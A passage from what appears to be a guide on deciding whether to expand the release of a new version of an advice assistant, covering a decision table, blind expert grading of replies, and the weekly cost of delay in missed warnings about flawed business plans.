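|---|---|---|---|
| B better | B better | Uneasy about B | Keep B at its current share and test the objection |
| B better | B worse | B better | Read the thumbs-down conversations, and continue if the warnings were justified and polite |
| B worse | B better | B better | Have accountants grade fresh replies from both versions, and check the judge's errors |
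| B worse | B better | Uneasy about B | Return to A |
| B better | B worse | Uneasy about B | Return to A |

To test an objection, the team gives the person who raised it a week to collect examples and turn them into a criterion. Graders then apply the criterion to replies from both versions without knowing which version produced each reply. If B does worse, the developers fix the fault and keep the criterion as a new test.

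If nobody can put the objection into words, the team can show several experts 60 pairs of replies to the same messages, with the versions hidden. If the experts prefer A's reply in 40 or more pairs, the team should keep A, because a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If their choices are evenly divided, the team can expand the release, but it should record the objection and look for the same problem in later reviews.

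The investigation needs a deadline because keeping version A also does harm. About 2,000 of the 20,000 conversations each week involve a flawed plan. Version A misses the flaw in 1,200 of them and version B in 400, so each week of delay leaves up to 800 more owners without a warning.
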